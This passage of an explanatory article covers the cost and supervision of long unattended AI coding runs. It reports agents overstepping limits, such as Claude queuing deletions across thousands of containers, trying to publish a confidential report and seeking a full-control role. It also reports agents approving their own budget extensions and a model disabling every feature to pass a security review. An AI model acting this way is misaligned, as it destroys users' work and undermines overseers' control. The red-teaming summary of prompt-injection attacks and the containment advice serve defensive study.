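In the example with one call a minute, a $30 cap would end the run at 1:30. A rule to stop after three identical failures without an edit would end it within about three minutes, at a cost of $0.60. The cap is still necessary because an agent can waste money in ways the rule doesn't cover, such as making a slightly different useless edit each time.

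Users may have to set a cap themselves. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on a single run's spending, tokens or working time, all off by default. A monthly limit for the whole team is a poor substitute because, as Microsoft points out, a runaway job can make hundreds of calls that each look normal, and the monthly bill won't show which run was responsible.

A limit on each run doesn't cap total spending, because it doesn't restrict the number of runs. A $15 cap on each of Carlini's sessions would have allowed the project to spend nearly $30,000. A loop that keeps starting new sessions also needs a limit on the total.

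A sudden stop can also leave a half-finished change behind. Gleap, a software company, uses a harness that prompts an agent to finish or summarise once it has used three quarters of its budget, and stops the agent when the budget runs out. For a coding job, the prompt could also tell the agent to save its work and list the tests that still fail.

The provider's own spending cap may not be permanent. According to the software company Torii, OpenAI removed hard spending caps from its service for programmers earlier in 2026 and restored them in July. Before a long run, it's worth checking that reaching the limit stops the calls and doesn't just trigger an email.

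### Can the agent decide when to stop spending?

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested whether an agent would manage its own token budget. Ramp sells spending controls, so it has an interest in the result. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a budget of 50,000 tokens for each bug it had to fix and put a running count in its prompt. Across more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. When the researchers added a tool for requesting more tokens, no agent used it in over 5,000 round trips.

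They then made the agent choose whether to continue or stop when it reached the limit. It approved its own extension 97% of the time when continuing was the default, and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. This isn't very surprising, since it had been told to fix the bug and stopping meant failing.

A separate model should be able to judge more impartially. Ramp Labs gave six models a summary of the files changed, tests run and tokens used, and asked each whether to extend the agent's budget. An approval scored 1 if the agent later succeeded and 0 if it failed, while a refusal always scored ½, so the best choice was to approve whenever the chance of success was above 50%.

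On 100 cases, half of which would have succeeded, the six models chose correctly whether to continue between 49% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.4 approved 58% of the runs worth continuing and 60% of those that weren't, so it did no better than chance. When a "colleague" gave bad advice, GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy fell to 6%. All six models chose correctly every time when the researchers told them the true chance of success, so they could do the calculation but couldn't estimate that chance themselves.

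A second model is therefore a weak safeguard unless it has better evidence than a description of the work. The number of newly passing tests is easier to interpret. For example, when an agent has 35 modules to port, the harness could extend the agent's budget only if another module has passed its tests since the last extension.

### One eight-hour run or four two-hour runs

A spending cap can't detect an agent that works efficiently on the wrong thing. Suppose an agent misreads a requirement 30 minutes into an eight-hour job, and all its later work depends on that mistake. A reviewer needs 15 minutes to notice the problem, and the agent then restarts from a version saved just before the mistake. The final review of the correct program takes an hour, and the agent costs $20 an hour.

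| | One run, reviewed at the end | Four two-hour runs | One check after two hours, then no more until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work thrown away | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Total agent time | 15.5 hours | 9.5 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Agent cost | $310 | $190 | $190 |
| Person's time | 75 minutes | 120 minutes | 75 minutes |

Four short runs use six hours less agent time than the single run but take 45 more minutes of the reviewer's time. They also can't run overnight unless someone gets up for the checks. The schedule in the last column avoids this. The agent starts at 20:00, the user finds the mistake at 22:00 and restarts the agent at 22:15, and the agent finishes at 5:45.

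A single early check does so well here because the mistake happens early and the reviewer notices it. If the reviewer notices the mistake only half the time at each intermediate check, but always at the final review, the average loss is 3.25 hours with four short runs, 4.5 hours with one early check and 7.5 hours with none.

Mistakes can happen later too. If a wrong turn is equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half the time between checks. Let k be the cost of a check, λ the number of wrong turns per hour and v the cost of losing an hour of work. With a check every c hours, the cost of supervision and lost work is roughly

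k/c + λvc/2

for each hour the agent runs. It is lowest when

c = √(2k/λv)

A 15-minute check by a developer who costs $100 an hour gives k = $25, and one wrong turn every eight hours gives λ = 0.125. If a lost hour costs only the agent's $20, the best interval is about four and a half hours. If it costs $100 because someone is waiting for the result, the best interval is two hours. These figures are rough, but they show why an urgent job needs more frequent checks than one that isn't due until next week.

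### Supervision that comes back as review

A long run also produces a lot of work to review. Holloran's agents once opened 36 pull requests in a single run, which would take six hours to check properly at ten minutes each. If the reviewer spends less time than that, some of the time the agents appear to save comes from less careful review.

The best evidence on this comes from a mid-sized software company that used AI heavily, though not necessarily in unattended runs. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

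The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase would have happened anyway. The main estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46, though the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Stricter comparisons of the effect of adopting AI gave increases of only 14% to 18%, which could be due to chance.

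Reviewing didn't keep up.

| | Early in the study | Near the end |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, and because there were also many more pull requests overall, the number without review grew about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

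The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a reviewer handling twice as many pull requests would have had about three and a half times as many lines to read. After the goal was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer, adjusted for size, to get from the first human review to the merge than others by the same author in the same month.

He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to understand later. Developers were also reading less of the code, so they may have missed faults they would otherwise have undone.

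Monthly spending on Claude Code at one company rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. That is roughly $1.60 per pull request at the start and $19 at the end, not counting review time. The company didn't limit AI spending and had many new projects, where the gains were largest, so other companies may gain less.

Open-source projects show a similar lack of review. *On Autopilot? (2026)* reports that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little or none of the existing code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

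Carlini, who used to look for security holes in large companies' products, worries that programmers will release software they have never checked. He writes that it is easy to see the tests pass and assume an autonomous job is done, when this is "rarely the case". A user can make review easier by having the agent submit small changes with test results attached, and by limiting how many can await review at once. An agent probably shouldn't produce 36 changes overnight if its user can review only eight in a morning.

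### When an agent damages something

Reviewing a run after it ends can't restore what the agent has already destroyed. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its service for programmers are irreversible. At that rate, an eight-hour run with 240 tool calls would contain about two such actions. The figure includes agents that send emails to customers, so the rate for coding alone may be lower.

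Four cases from 2026 show what can go wrong. In the last two, auto mode blocked the action before it did any damage.

| What the agent did | What was lost or at risk | What would contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents porting Bun ran git commands in a folder they shared | Other agents' unfinished work | A separate copy for each agent, with work saved often to a place they can't erase |
| GPT-6 Astra applied fixes from a security review of a game | Every feature of the product, which Astra had switched off | Tests of each feature, and the previous version to return to |
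| Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers at Anthropic and queued deletions | Training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs | A login that covers only the agent's own jobs, and saved copies of the training progress |
| Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed | Confidential information | Network access only to approved addresses |

The Bun agents destroyed work, but only what they had written in the previous few minutes of a new project. The same mistake in the only copy of a program could have done much more damage. In the case Willison describes, Astra deleted nothing, but it made the insecure features secure by turning them off. A container wouldn't have prevented this, because Astra's job was to edit that code, but a test that logged in and used each feature would have failed at once.

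The attempted deletions at Anthropic happened in a long-running session. A backup would have protected the data but wouldn't have recovered the hours of computing lost if the jobs had stopped. A login without permission to delete other people's jobs would have protected both. In another session, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. A person should create an agent's logins before the run, so that the agent never needs the power to grant itself access.

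A container stops an agent from deleting files elsewhere on the computer, but it doesn't protect a database that the agent can reach with a password stored inside the container. Backups are no protection either if the agent's login can delete them. Someone should also test a backup before the run by restoring it once.

These limits take effort to set up. Anthropic describes isolating an agent as safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability needs its own configuration. Giving the agent a developer's full login and telling it to be careful takes less work, but the agent may not follow the instructions. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of one of its own long-running models after it acted against its instructions.

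Text from outside the project, such as a web page or a downloaded file, can also contain instructions meant to hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But repeated attempts at the same attack aren't independent, and with no successes across 72 different attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, even for attacks of the same kind. Willison worries about prompt injection more than about accidents, so he looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

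An agent working on the date library needs only a copy of the code, the tests and a compiler inside a container, with no passwords and no internet connection except to the model. The worst it can do is ruin the copy and spend its budget. An agent that has to change a live billing system can't work under the same restrictions. Anthropic recommends that a person review each high-stakes change to a live system, even with auto mode on.
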